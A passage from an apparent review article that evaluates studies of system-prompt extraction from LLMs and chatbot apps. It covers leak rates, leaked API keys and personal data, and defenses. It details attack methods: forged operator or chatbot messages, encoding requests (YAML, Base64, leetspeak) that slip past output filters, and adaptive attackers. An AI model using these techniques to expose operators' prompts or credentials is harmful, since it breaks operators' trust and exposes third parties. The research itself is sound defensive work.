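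Similar evidence exists for Grok. *Grok API*, a page in a community collection of leaked prompts, describes a short block of policies between special tags in API calls. JustAsk's only verbatim success was a tagged block of this kind, recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast.

The extraction from GPT-5.2-Codex looks less convincing when compared with the text Hughes found for GPT-5. The extracted prompt contained core principles, an order of priority, constraints and standard refusals, most of which have no counterpart in Hughes's text. The two models may have different hidden prompts, but the last messages of JustAsk's 11-turn conversation asked for a template, presented as a fictional example. The researchers treat the result as a disguised copy of the real prompt. A model that complied with such a request would write something plausible whether or not it had hidden instructions.

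Claude Opus 4.5 first described its identity and principles but denied having a verbatim document. If that call included no system prompt, the denial was correct. The researchers recorded this attempt as partial and later counted a five-message conversation with the same model as a success.

Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer, but all eleven still count as successful extractions. Step3, made by StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the technique. The researchers attribute such errors to training on text produced by other companies' models. This explanation is sensible but weakens their case, because an operator is unlikely to have put a competitor's name in its system prompt, and if a model's stated identity comes from training data, its supposed guidelines may too.

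A hidden prompt is therefore likely for Grok and plausible for OpenAI's recent models. For most of the others, nothing establishes that one existed.

### The researchers' defense

To check whether the models had invented their answers, Zheng and colleagues compared their Grok extraction with xAI's published prompt and found a similarity of 0.89. For one of Claude Code's subagents, the extracted text had a similarity of 0.94 to the prompt others had recovered by unpacking the software.

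These comparisons show that JustAsk can recover real instructions from some products. They are weak evidence about the other models, since Grok revealed its instructions most readily of the 41 and Claude Code wasn't one of them. In tests on two open-source coding tools, the extracted prompt's similarity to the one in the source code was 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI, which the researchers call "a strong oracle validation", but only 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

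They also argue that the extracted prompts have the structure that published research describes for production prompts, and report that 91% contain explicit statements of priority. But their full results table marks a priority order for only 12 of the 41 models. Even 91% would be weak evidence that the extractions are real, because a model could have learned from public documents what a system prompt usually looks like.

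Their strongest statistical argument is a correlation of 0.94, in controlled runs, between how closely extractions agreed with one another and how similar they were to the real prompt. But every controlled run had a hidden prompt, so the correlation can't show that agreement distinguishes a real prompt from a model's habitual description of itself.

The researchers added to this problem by building their controlled prompts from the identities and guidelines that JustAsk had already extracted from the same models. A model that ignored its hidden prompt and repeated its usual self-description could therefore score well. Arbitrary facts that the model had no other way of knowing would make a better test. The researchers included secrets such as access keys in earlier designs but dropped them, partly because the secrets "proved impractical to extract".

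Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that, without a public ground truth, the consistency score measures agreement and not accuracy. They add that most of the recovered texts are descriptions and that providers may have changed their prompts since January 2026. These are substantial concessions, since they claim "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" in the abstract. The study is good evidence that many models produce repeatable descriptions of themselves, but it does not establish that 41 hidden prompts leaked.

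### Collections of leaked prompts

Enthusiasts collect extracted prompts in public GitHub repositories. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, used six of these repositories to audit the prompts of 88 commercial products. They first tried to check whether the texts were authentic.

The maintainers told Lin and colleagues that they repeat an extraction in separate chat sessions and check that the text is coherent and fits the product. The researchers then looked for each prompt in the other five repositories. They measured the overlap between two versions by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the combined length of both texts.

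Of the 88 prompts, 50 had another version in at least one other repository. The overlap with the closest version exceeded 70% for 22 prompts and 90% for 12, including 8 that were nearly identical. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one repository, so readers have to rely on the maintainers' own checks that they are authentic.

Two copies of a prompt can have a low overlap even if both are genuine. One repository's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, and another's has 237,000 because it includes full descriptions of the tools. Even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 60%. The two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by 26.1%, which the researchers attribute to different capture dates and tool settings.

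Lin and colleagues take high overlap between repositories as confirmation that nobody fabricated the prompts, but this follows only if the maintainers extracted them independently. Maintainers can copy from one another or from the same social media post, and two copies of an invented prompt would match perfectly.

The label "system prompt" can also cover different kinds of text. One collection has an entry called *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), dated 23 April, that introduces Grok's "system prompts and guidelines" and then lists them as notes. A second *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), dated 4 May, lists much the same tools, but in full sentences addressed to the model. The first looks like a summary, and the second looks more like the original. Each entry links to the shared conversation it came from, so readers can at least see how the text was obtained.

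These repositories are most useful for studying what prompts contain, especially when independent extractions share long passages word for word. They are poor evidence of how often chatbots leak. Lin and colleagues warn that they probably over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract or whose users are technically minded, and under-represent those with stronger protection. Chatbots that resisted every attempt don't appear in them, so nobody can calculate a leak rate from the entries alone.

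## How often deployed chatbots leak, and what the leaked prompts contain

A leak rate is the share of tested applications from which at least one attack query extracted the system prompt. Several groups have measured it on live products, mostly applications that outside developers built on public platforms. In each study, the best method extracted what the researchers accepted as the system prompt from more than two-thirds of the applications tested.

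### Applications on six builder platforms

In a study published in June 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms where people build and share chatbots: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. Applications on the GPT Store and Poe mostly consist of a system prompt on top of an existing model. On the other four platforms, developers can also add tools and multi-step workflows.

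The researchers collected attack queries that security enthusiasts had already published. An automated system sent each query to each application 10 times through the ordinary user interface. When a developer had provided contact details, the researchers asked whether the recovered text was the real system prompt. Otherwise, they required the suspected prompt to appear, with consistent content, in at least 7 of the 10 replies to the same query. Two researchers then reviewed the replies separately, and both had to agree that the application had leaked.

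The researchers report the results under letters instead of the platforms' names:

| Platform | Applications that leaked, out of 200 | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |
| All six | 1,064 of 1,200 | 88.7% |

About half of the leaking applications had a defensive instruction in their prompts.

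The 7-in-10 rule could make the rate too low, because an attacker needs the prompt only once. An application that reveals its prompt in half of its replies to a query has only a 17% chance of doing so at least 7 times in 10, but a 99.9% chance of doing so at least once. The researchers would probably count it as secure unless another query worked more reliably.

The rule could also produce false positives. Ten replies to the same query may agree because the query pushes the model toward a particular answer, so agreement between different queries would be better evidence. The researchers also accepted replies that agreed only in meaning, so the 88.7% includes semantic as well as verbatim extraction. Invented prompts are less of a concern here than in tests of bare API calls, because these applications depend on a developer's prompt and so normally had one to extract.

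The published counts don't separate the leaks that developers confirmed from those that reviewers judged, but Yang and colleagues contacted only 368 developers directly. If each of them had one application in the sample, developers confirmed at most 35% of the leaks, and reviewers judged at least 696.

### What the sample represents

The overall rate is an average that weights the platforms equally, even though some host many more applications than others. Weighting by size would change the average, but it would still fall between the lowest and highest platform rates, 81.0% and 93.5%.

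The choice of applications within each platform could matter more. Yang and colleagues selected them by popularity, function and category rather than purely at random. Covering many categories prevents one common kind of chatbot from dominating the results. Selecting by popularity probably gives well-known applications a larger share of the sample than they have on the platform. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) goes further and covers only the top-ranked applications in each GPT Store category.

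Suppose 5% of a platform's applications are popular, and that 85% of the popular applications and 95% of the obscure ones leak. A sample split evenly between the two groups would give a leak rate of 90%, but the rate for the whole platform would be 94.5%. If the popular applications received 90% of all visits, 86% of visits would be to applications that leak. In reality, popular applications may leak more often than obscure ones, since Yang and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two groups.

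The gap between platforms D and F is probably not due to chance. Their rates differ by 12.5 percentage points, while sampling error with 200 randomly chosen applications per platform would be about five points for D and three for F. Because the platforms are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the ones with tools and workflows leaked less than the GPT Store and Poe.

Applications on the same platform often share a model, so they aren't fully independent tests. Updating that model could change the leak rate for many applications at once, even if no developer edits a prompt.

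### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues also classified the contents of the leaked prompts. The last column below converts their percentages into approximate numbers of applications.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
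| Credentials and other access details | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal safety rules | 0.8% | 9 |

Task logic describes the application's job and the rules for doing it. The researchers consider this enough for an attacker to rebuild or clone the application. Workflow details include the names of workflows, how the application calls its tools, and the information that passes between them. Knowledge-base content comes from private documents that the developer attached to the application.

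The personal data included developers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. The credentials included API keys, which give a program access to an outside service, often at the key owner's expense. The developer of one popular travel-planning application had put a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in the system prompt so the application could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt also obtained the key.

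The internal safety rules came mainly from platform A. They were instructions to the underlying model on how to resist manipulation. An attacker who has read such rules knows which requests the model should refuse and can word new requests to get around the rules.

The researchers describe the leaks in their abstract as "often exposing sensitive information like third-party API keys". Their figures don't support "often" for credentials, which appeared in about 1 in 60 leaking applications. About 85% of the leaking applications revealed only task logic, even if no prompt belonged to more than one of the five smaller categories. Most developers therefore mainly lost the prompt itself, and its value depends on how much work went into it. The few whose prompts included a key or a home address had a more immediate problem.

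### Chatbots on ordinary websites

Many small businesses and organizations add chatbots to their websites with plugins, ready-made software that connects a site to a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 such plugins, which they found on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the web. They tried to collect system prompts from 300 randomly selected sites that used the most popular plugin, which they don't name, and succeeded on 219 (73%).

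In 8 of the 17 plugins, the visitor's browser supplied the conversation history that goes to the model with each new message, and the plugin didn't check whether that history was genuine. A visitor with some technical knowledge could therefore change the request after it left the chat window and add fake messages attributed to the chatbot or the operator.

Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's. An attacker can exploit this by forging the marker that shows who wrote a message, so that a request for the system prompt looks like an instruction from the operator.

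A plain request for the system prompt, with no forgery, worked on 1% of the sites. A forged operator message raised the rate to 56%, and a forged chatbot message raised it to 55%. Each forgery worked on roughly 50 sites where the other failed, so the combined rate reached 73%.

The 1% figure is for one simple request, so it doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve by typing. Yang and colleagues also used only typed messages, but they tried a collection of attack queries and repeated each one 10 times. The two studies tested different products and models, so the gap between 1% and 88.7% can't be attributed to persistence alone.

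A laboratory experiment by Kaya and colleagues isolates the effect of access more clearly. They built a simulated shop chatbot and tried to extract its system prompt from 11 commercial models, running each test 10 times. When they sent the attack as a user message, it succeeded in 31 of 110 runs with the least restrictive of three system prompts and in 1 of 220 runs with the two stricter ones. When they put the attack in a forged chatbot message instead, it succeeded in about 40% of runs with all three prompts. They used a single fixed attack, and 25 of the 31 successes came from Google's Gemini models.

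On the live websites, the researchers had no original prompts to compare with the replies. They counted a leak when a reply contained at least three sentences that looked like parts of a system prompt, such as commands to the model, a description of its role or limits on its behavior. Paraphrases also counted. This standard is loose because a model could invent three such sentences.

About 76% of the recovered prompts were minor variations on templates that the plugin or other sources provided. This makes the result more convincing, because a reply that closely follows a known template is unlikely to be made up. It also means that most of the leaks exposed little of the website owner's own writing. Only about 53 of the 300 sites yielded a prompt that differed substantially from a template.

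Of the recovered prompts, 97% included instructions to turn away questions outside the chatbot's intended scope. About a third (36%) closely resembled a template for a sales agent that responds positively, without strict limits. Another 33% resembled a stricter version with instructions not to disclose data or take on unrelated tasks. The researchers considered the template-based prompts non-sensitive, but they also found chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer service conversations. They attribute these disclosures, which a leak rate for system prompts doesn't measure, to the data that website owners had used to customize their chatbots.

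The 73% figure describes the plugin before December 2024. By then, its developer had moved the conversation record to the server. The contents of prompts may also have changed, because the plugin gained support for tools such as web search and appointment booking in February 2025, and it places the instructions for them in the system prompt. By April, 144 chatbots had at least one tool switched on, and 42 of them used tools that the site's developers had defined.

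Some website prompts could be read without attacking the model. Four of the 17 plugins exposed the operator's system prompt in plain text, and about 1,200 websites used one of those four in April 2025. The developer of one of the plugins fixed the problem promptly after the researchers reported it. These cases don't count as extraction, so a measured leak rate can understate how many prompts an outsider could read.

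### Earlier tests on the GPT Store and Poe

Most earlier measurements concern custom GPTs, chatbots that people build on ChatGPT and can offer through the GPT Store. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) covers 200 from outside developers and 16 made by OpenAI. Using simple attack queries and up to three attempts per chatbot, the researchers extracted system prompts from 97.2%, or about 210 of the 216. Some of these prompts contained instructions not to share them.

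The researchers took the third-party applications from an online repository, so their sample, like Yang and colleagues', may not represent all applications on the platform. Still, extraction failed in only 6 of 216 cases, which left little doubt that extracting prompts from custom GPTs was easy in late 2023.

A smaller survey, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), tested 50 custom GPTs against four attacks. One tried to extract the prompt, another tried to extract the files the developer had uploaded, and two tried to make the chatbot depart from its task or rules. An attacker who extracts a prompt can't always get the files too. A GPT called Francisco Santolo revealed its prompt but not its files, while Tennis Insight revealed both. Another, Art Mystic, resisted all four attacks.

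Hui and colleagues tested their optimized queries on 50 Poe applications, randomly selected from those whose developers had made their system prompts public. The queries recovered 68% of the prompts, counting only exact matches, ignoring punctuation. This test had better ground truth because they could compare each result with the original prompt.

The sample also excluded every application whose developer kept the prompt confidential. Those developers might have added instructions against disclosure, which developers who publish their prompts have no reason to do. The 68% is therefore good evidence that the method recovered exact wording from live products, but it isn't an estimate of the extraction rate across all of Poe.

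In December 2024, Nie and colleagues reported that their trained attack model, PrivAgent, extracted the system prompts of all 12 popular GPT Store applications they tested. They had developed the queries against GPT-4o in the laboratory and used them on the store's applications without further training. Without the original prompts for comparison, they judged success by reading the replies. In an appendix, they considered the texts from their method "more likely to be the real system prompts" than those from other methods.

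Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true leak rate well below 100%. If the rate were 78%, all 12 applications in a random sample would still leak about 5% of the time. These 12 also came from the store's leaderboard, so the result is even weaker evidence about obscure applications.

In the same test, handwritten queries from earlier work succeeded on 9 of the 12 applications (75%), but PLeak, an earlier optimized method by Hui and colleagues, succeeded on only about 2. Nie and colleagues had optimized PLeak's queries on a small Llama model, which may explain the poor result. PLeak's 68% success rate on Poe therefore can't be treated as its general success rate.

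*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) reports leak rates from 88.54% to 95.31% across categories of application. The narrow range suggests that an application's subject made little difference to whether it leaked. The researchers used a single attack query for this test, so an attacker who tried several might have done better.

### Which rates can be compared

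The table lists the main tests on live products by date of publication. "Typed" means the researchers sent ordinary messages, including ones that software wrote or sent for them.

| Study and date | Target | Sample | Access | Success criterion | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, November 2023 | Custom GPTs | 216 | Typed, up to three attempts | Researchers obtained the prompt | 97.2% |
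| Hui and colleagues, May 2024 | Poe applications with public prompts | 50, chosen at random | Typed, optimized queries | Exact match with the real prompt, ignoring punctuation | 68% |
| Nie and colleagues, December 2024 | Popular GPT Store applications | 12 | Typed, queries from a trained model | Researchers' judgment | 100% |
| *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, May 2025 | Custom GPTs | Applications from all categories | Typed, one query | Reply revealed the developer's instructions | 88.5–95.3%, by category |
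| Kaya and colleagues, November 2025 | Websites using one chatbot plugin | 300, chosen at random | Altered requests | At least three prompt-like sentences | 73% |
| Kaya and colleagues, same sites | Websites using one chatbot plugin | 300 | Typed, one plain request | At least three prompt-like sentences | 1% |
| Yang and colleagues, June 2026 | Applications on six builder platforms | 1,200 | Typed, published queries, 10 times each | Developer confirmation, or agreement in 7 of 10 replies and between two reviewers | 88.7% |

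The results for custom GPTs from 2023 and 2025 are the most alike. Both studies used simple typed queries on many applications from the same company's platform. Yang and colleagues' figures extend this comparison to 2026, because one of their six anonymous platforms is the GPT Store. The store's leak rate must be between 81.0% and 93.5%.

These results suggest that extraction from custom GPTs remained easy for years after researchers first reported it. OpenAI may have made its models more resistant, but the results don't show whether the rate fell from 97.2%, because the later studies used different queries, samples and standards of proof. To measure a trend reliably, researchers would need to send the same queries to the same applications at intervals and judge the replies in the same way.

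The rate on Poe can't be compared directly with the others, because Hui and colleagues counted only exact matches, while Yang and colleagues didn't require exact wording. Requiring exact wording can only lower a rate or leave it unchanged, so the lower figure for Poe doesn't show that its applications were better protected.

The 73% for website chatbots measures what an attacker could do by exploiting a fault in the plugin, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures. The 1% for a plain request is closer to what an ordinary visitor could do, but the other studies have no equivalent figure because they mostly used queries designed for extraction.

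Yang and colleagues' result is the most useful guide for operators with applications on the builder platforms, because it covers several companies, counts the applications that didn't leak and uses publicly available queries. These operators should expect their prompts to leak if someone makes a moderate effort. The researchers attacked every application in the sample, so the rate doesn't measure how often people make that effort. An obscure chatbot's prompt may be easy to extract but stay private because nobody tries.

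### The large companies' own chatbots

None of these samples includes the main chatbots of the large AI companies, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. There may be no leak rate based on a sample of such products. Most of the public evidence is individual extractions, small tests of named products and collections of leaked prompts, which don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

Zheng and colleagues tested 41 models from many companies, but they used API calls, most of them with no proven hidden prompt, so their results don't give a leak rate for finished chatbots. They report that 85% of the models (35 of 41) yielded an extraction on the first attempt. Three more needed two or three attempts, and the other three needed at least four.

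The rates from builder platforms don't transfer easily to the companies' own products either. These companies control the model and the filters as well as the prompt, which may be much longer. In laboratory tests, Li and colleagues found that an existing attack recovered less of longer, more complex prompts. A yes-or-no leak rate doesn't capture this difference, since recovering a few sections of a very long prompt can count the same as recovering all of a short one.

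A percentage leak rate for flagship chatbots isn't very informative because there are so few of them. In a sample of five, one product changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers could learn more by sending a fixed set of queries to each chatbot many times and recording the date, the model version and how much of the system prompt each reply revealed.

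## What each kind of hardening achieves

An operator can tell the model to keep its prompt secret, check replies before they reach the user, or replace the prompt's text with numbers that no user can read. The model's developer can also train it to refuse. Each measure stops some attacks in the laboratory. How well those results predict protection for a live product depends largely on whether the test let the attacker change tactics after meeting the defense, as a real attacker would.

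### Defensive instructions

A defensive instruction takes one sentence and needs no extra software. About 52% of the applications that leaked to Yang and colleagues had one, or about 553 applications. The researchers couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that resisted, so the exact leak rate among applications with an instruction is unknown. It was at least about 80%, since that is the rate if all 136 had an instruction (553 of 689).

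Zheng and colleagues measured the effect in the laboratory on four commercial models. They gave each model three versions of a known system prompt: one with no defensive instruction, one with a polite sentence against sharing the configuration, and one with about 2,500 characters that described the attack types in JustAsk's catalog and supplied a refusal to use against them. The table shows how similar the extractions were to the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match.

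| Model | No instruction | Plain sentence | List of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain sentence lowered similarity to the hidden prompt by 6.0%, and the list of attacks lowered it by 18.4%. The list covered every kind of technique in the attacker's fixed catalog, an advantage real operators lack because they can't know what an attacker will try. The list also warned the model about requests for JSON, flattery and questions about what it is, all of which ordinary users send. The experiment didn't measure how many harmless requests the models refused.

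Zheng and colleagues regard 18.4% as the practical upper limit on the protection a prompt's wording can provide when the operator reaches the model through an API. One instruction is too few to establish a limit, and *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, April 2026) found much larger effects, though on a different measure. Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets such as access keys, and kept the 46 whose secrets the models withheld when asked directly. They then asked for the instructions in various formats, including YAML (a configuration file format), Base64 (which encodes text as letters and digits) and leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking digits).

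Next, the researchers, from the test-equipment maker Keysight, had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt. The new versions prohibited partial as well as complete disclosure, specified when to refuse, and put confidentiality above any user request. The table gives the share of prompts that leaked at least partly before and after the rewrite.

| Model | YAML | Leetspeak | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
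| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.7% → 63.0% | 34.8% → 6.5% | 8.7% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.8% → 34.8% | 19.6% → 10.9% | 4.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.9% → 4.3% | 13.0% → 0% | 4.3% → 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.1% → 54.3% | 60.9% → 65.2% | 8.7% → 4.3% |

Three other models also leaked less after the rewrite, but their published rates fit samples of about 30 prompts instead of 46.

Better wording clearly helped against these requests, although the benefit varied widely between models. The attacker sent the same request for every format and never reacted to a refusal. Sahu and colleagues noticed that adding a single word to the request could raise the leak rate substantially, so an attacker free to rephrase would probably undo some of the improvement. They say that the improvement came without rules aimed at particular attacks, but the rewriting process they describe includes telling the model to refuse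 requests to transform or encode protected text, and the test consisted of exactly those requests.

In the other April study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used an attacker that adapted. They put three invented credentials in a system prompt and had a language model try to extract them in rounds of ten messages. After each round, the attacking model rewrote the messages that had revealed the most and added strategies it had rarely or never tried. A reply with all three credentials scored 0.9 out of 1.

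None of the defenses that the researchers tested individually allowed such a score within 25 rounds, but all except the output filter did with more rounds. Security rules in the prompt failed at round 49. Tags that marked the user's text as data lasted until round 84, labels that gave the system prompt a higher priority until round 247, and rules at both the start and the end of the prompt until round 277. Each of these defenses faced only one long campaign, so their order may be partly due to luck. Still, a test with only 250 messages would have made all of them look much stronger than they were.

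The same defenses worked better in combination. With all of them active except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and no reply scored above 0.10. A reply with that score could reveal the assistant's name or a couple of phrases, but not a single credential. The abstract's claim that every defense relying on the model "eventually broke" is a harsh description of this result.

Most of the authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells tests of AI systems. Their paper recommends keeping sensitive systems away from the public until tools like the company's own have verified the defenses. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how they defined a leak, especially in their test of output filters, though it doesn't invalidate the measurements.

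### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in the attention mechanism. When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads computes

Attn(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here q is a vector for the token in production and has nothing to do with the user's query. K contains a "key" vector for each token in the input, V contains the information each of those tokens can contribute, and d_k is the length of a key. Multiplying q by a token's key and dividing by √d_k gives that token's score, ℓ_i. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

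a_i = e^(ℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j)

Because the total is fixed, the words of a defensive instruction compete for attention with the words of the attack query. The researchers measured the outcome as a ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention from the reply's tokens to a token of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the same average for the attack query. A ratio near 0 means the instruction has almost no direct influence through attention.

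The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attack queries, for a total of 200,000 cases on each of three open models. The ratio measuring a model's attention to the defensive instruction tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, often from the first token of the reply. They call this shift "attention drift".

They also traced where the difference arises. The model's internal representations of the two groups of tokens were about equally strong, and the keys differed only slightly. A clear gap appeared in the scores, and the softmax widened it. Most scores were negative and became tiny weights, so the few tokens with scores of zero or more received most of the attention. The researchers approximate the balance between the two groups as

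P_adv / P_def ≈ (n_adv ρ_adv / n_def ρ_def) × e^(μ_adv − μ_def)

In this formula, P is a group's total attention, n is its number of tokens, ρ is the share of those tokens with non-negative scores, and μ is the average of those scores. In successful attacks on Llama-2-7B, ρ was 1.54% for attack queries and 1.39% for defensive instructions, and μ was 0.335 and 0.242, respectively. If the two are equally long, the attack query gets about 1.11 × 1.10, or 1.2 times as much attention. The same calculation gives 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

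These advantages are modest, and the averages alone are not enough to support the researchers' claim that attack queries "dominate." A few tokens with very high scores could account for the difference, since the exponential gives them much more weight and averaging obscures them.

The evidence is also correlational and comes from models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A refusal often draws on the wording of the instruction that calls for it, so high attention to the instruction may be part of producing a refusal that other processes in the model have already made likely.

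### Training the model to refuse

Developers can also train a model to give the operator's instructions more weight. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed a general method called the "instruction hierarchy", which fine-tunes the model to favor the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text returned by tools.

This ranking is better suited to stopping attempts to override instructions than to stopping extraction. A request to repeat earlier text conflicts with no other instruction unless the system prompt forbids disclosure. Even then, the model has to recognize that a seemingly technical request would disclose the prompt.

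Sahu and colleagues selected system prompts whose secrets the models did not reveal when asked directly. Requests for YAML still produced leaks for 50% to 96% of these prompts, depending on the model. Because of how the prompts were selected, these figures don't describe system prompts in general, but they do show that a score for resistance to extraction means little without the list of attacks used to measure it. On this set, GPT-4.1-mini would score 100% against direct questions and about 4% against requests for YAML.

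Deep and colleagues tested newer models with the developers' default safety settings and no added defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three credentials and some of the surrounding text within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all three, but it reached its highest score only after 300 rounds. Each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude's slower result could mean that it defends better or that it attacks worse. The test also favored the attacker because it didn't instruct the models to keep anything secret, as an operator who wanted secrecy would.

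Training against a known attack can produce stronger results, as it did for the open model that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned, but most application developers can't retrain the models they use.

### Output filters

A filter checks the reply after the model has written it, so it doesn't matter how an attacker persuaded the model to comply. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version that returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. It cut the success rate of their original attack, which depended on verbatim copies, to 0% on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters.

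With a filter in place, asking for altered output still recovered 68% to 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the prompt collection. These rates were only 20 to 26 percentage points lower than without a filter. The average recovery rate for a Vicuna model with 33 billion parameters was 35%.

A more capable model helps the attacker because it can apply more formats accurately, while the filter still recognizes only the patterns its programmer anticipated. The programmer can add a Base64 decoder, but the attacker can switch to another encoding.

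A model may still refuse to leak its prompt in an encoding it can produce. Sahu and colleagues first checked which encodings each model could produce, yet GPT-4.1-mini leaked only 8.7% of prompts when asked for Base64. YAML worked far more often, but it usually keeps sentences in their original wording, so a five-word filter would probably catch many of those leaks. Filters and training may therefore complement each other, because the formats that leak most often are easy to filter, and some formats that evade a filter leak less often. Leetspeak is a weak point in this combination because it would escape a plain text match and worked on 34.8% of prompts before the rewrite and 6.5% afterward.

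Filters can also block harmless replies. The Claude 3 prompt described in the first section includes the words "happy to help with writing". A chatbot with that prompt might use those five words when a user asks what it can do, and the filter would return nothing. Requiring a longer match would block fewer harmless replies but let longer pieces of the prompt through. A blocked reply can also help an attacker, who may suspect that it contained part of the prompt.

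The strongest published result for filters comes from Deep and colleagues, who recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on two setups with a filter that blocked replies containing pieces of the system prompt. They counted leaks by searching for much the same thing: a credential in plain text, the assistant's name, or at least seven consecutive words from the prompt. If the model had written a credential backward or in Base64, the filter would have let it through and it would not have been counted as a leak.

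This also limited how well the attacker could adapt, because the attacking model built on high-scoring messages and an encoded credential would have scored nothing. The test is therefore good evidence that the filter blocked plain copies under sustained attack. It did not measure how many encoded copies could have passed, although Zhang and colleagues had already shown that some can.

### Detection without matching words

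Some defenses look for signs of an attack or leak that don't depend on the prompt's exact wording. One kind screens the user's message before the model sees it. Yang and colleagues tried DataSentinel, a detector other researchers had built to catch messages that hijack a model's task, and it recognized only 38.3% of their attack queries. Many of the queries it missed asked the model to repeat or analyze earlier text, which doesn't hijack its task. Deep and colleagues tested a screen that combined fixed rules with a language model, and it was the first of their defenses to fail, at round 39.

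PromptKeeper calculates the average log probability of a reply's tokens and compares it with the range for ordinary replies from the same application. If the value falls too far outside that range, PromptKeeper has the model write another reply. This could in principle catch a paraphrased leak that a word filter would miss.

Yang and colleagues tested it on LeakBench, a set of 50 system prompts from public collections, each with about 100 ordinary questions. For each of three open models, the benchmark has 200 attack queries, including published ones and optimized ones from PLeak. GPT-4.1 graded the results from 1 to 10 for leakage, which is how much of the prompt a reply to an attack reveals, and for usefulness, which is how well the chatbot still answers ordinary questions. The table gives leakage first and usefulness second.

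| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not tested |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

With PromptKeeper, two models leaked much less than with a defensive instruction, but Llama-3.1 leaked hardly less. PromptKeeper also made all three models considerably less useful. The researchers attribute this loss of usefulness to false alarms. Ordinary replies to open-ended questions vary so much in probability that many look like leaks.

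The researchers also tested four prompt additions proposed in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, including random tokens and a decoy prompt for attackers to find. Leakage scores for these additions ranged from 5.25 to 7.09, with no consistent improvement over a plain defensive instruction.

### Replacing the prompt with numbers

PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the readable prompt from the model's input. PromptObfuscation replaces it with a "soft prompt", a series of vectors that the model receives in place of the prompt's word vectors. An optimization procedure adjusts these vectors until the model answers sample questions much as it did with the original prompt. SysVec takes a similar approach, but adds its vectors to the model's intermediate layers. The model has no prompt text to copy, which explains the very low leakage scores, but an attacker can still try to infer rules from ordinary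 replies.

The same substitution also makes the chatbot less useful. The vectors are optimized to reproduce the prompt's effects on a limited set of questions, and real prompts often contain rules that those questions never touch. If none of the questions concerns refunds, for instance, the optimization does nothing to preserve a rule about refunds, and the user may get a fluent answer that violates it.

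Yang and colleagues built three test applications on a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to see how such defenses work in practice. PromptObfuscation preserved the behavior of a chatbot with a simple persona but did much worse with an agent that had many rules. The researchers couldn't try SysVec there because their software gave no access to the model's intermediate layers. An operator who rents a model through an ordinary text API has the same problem.

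### Keeping the text and directing attention

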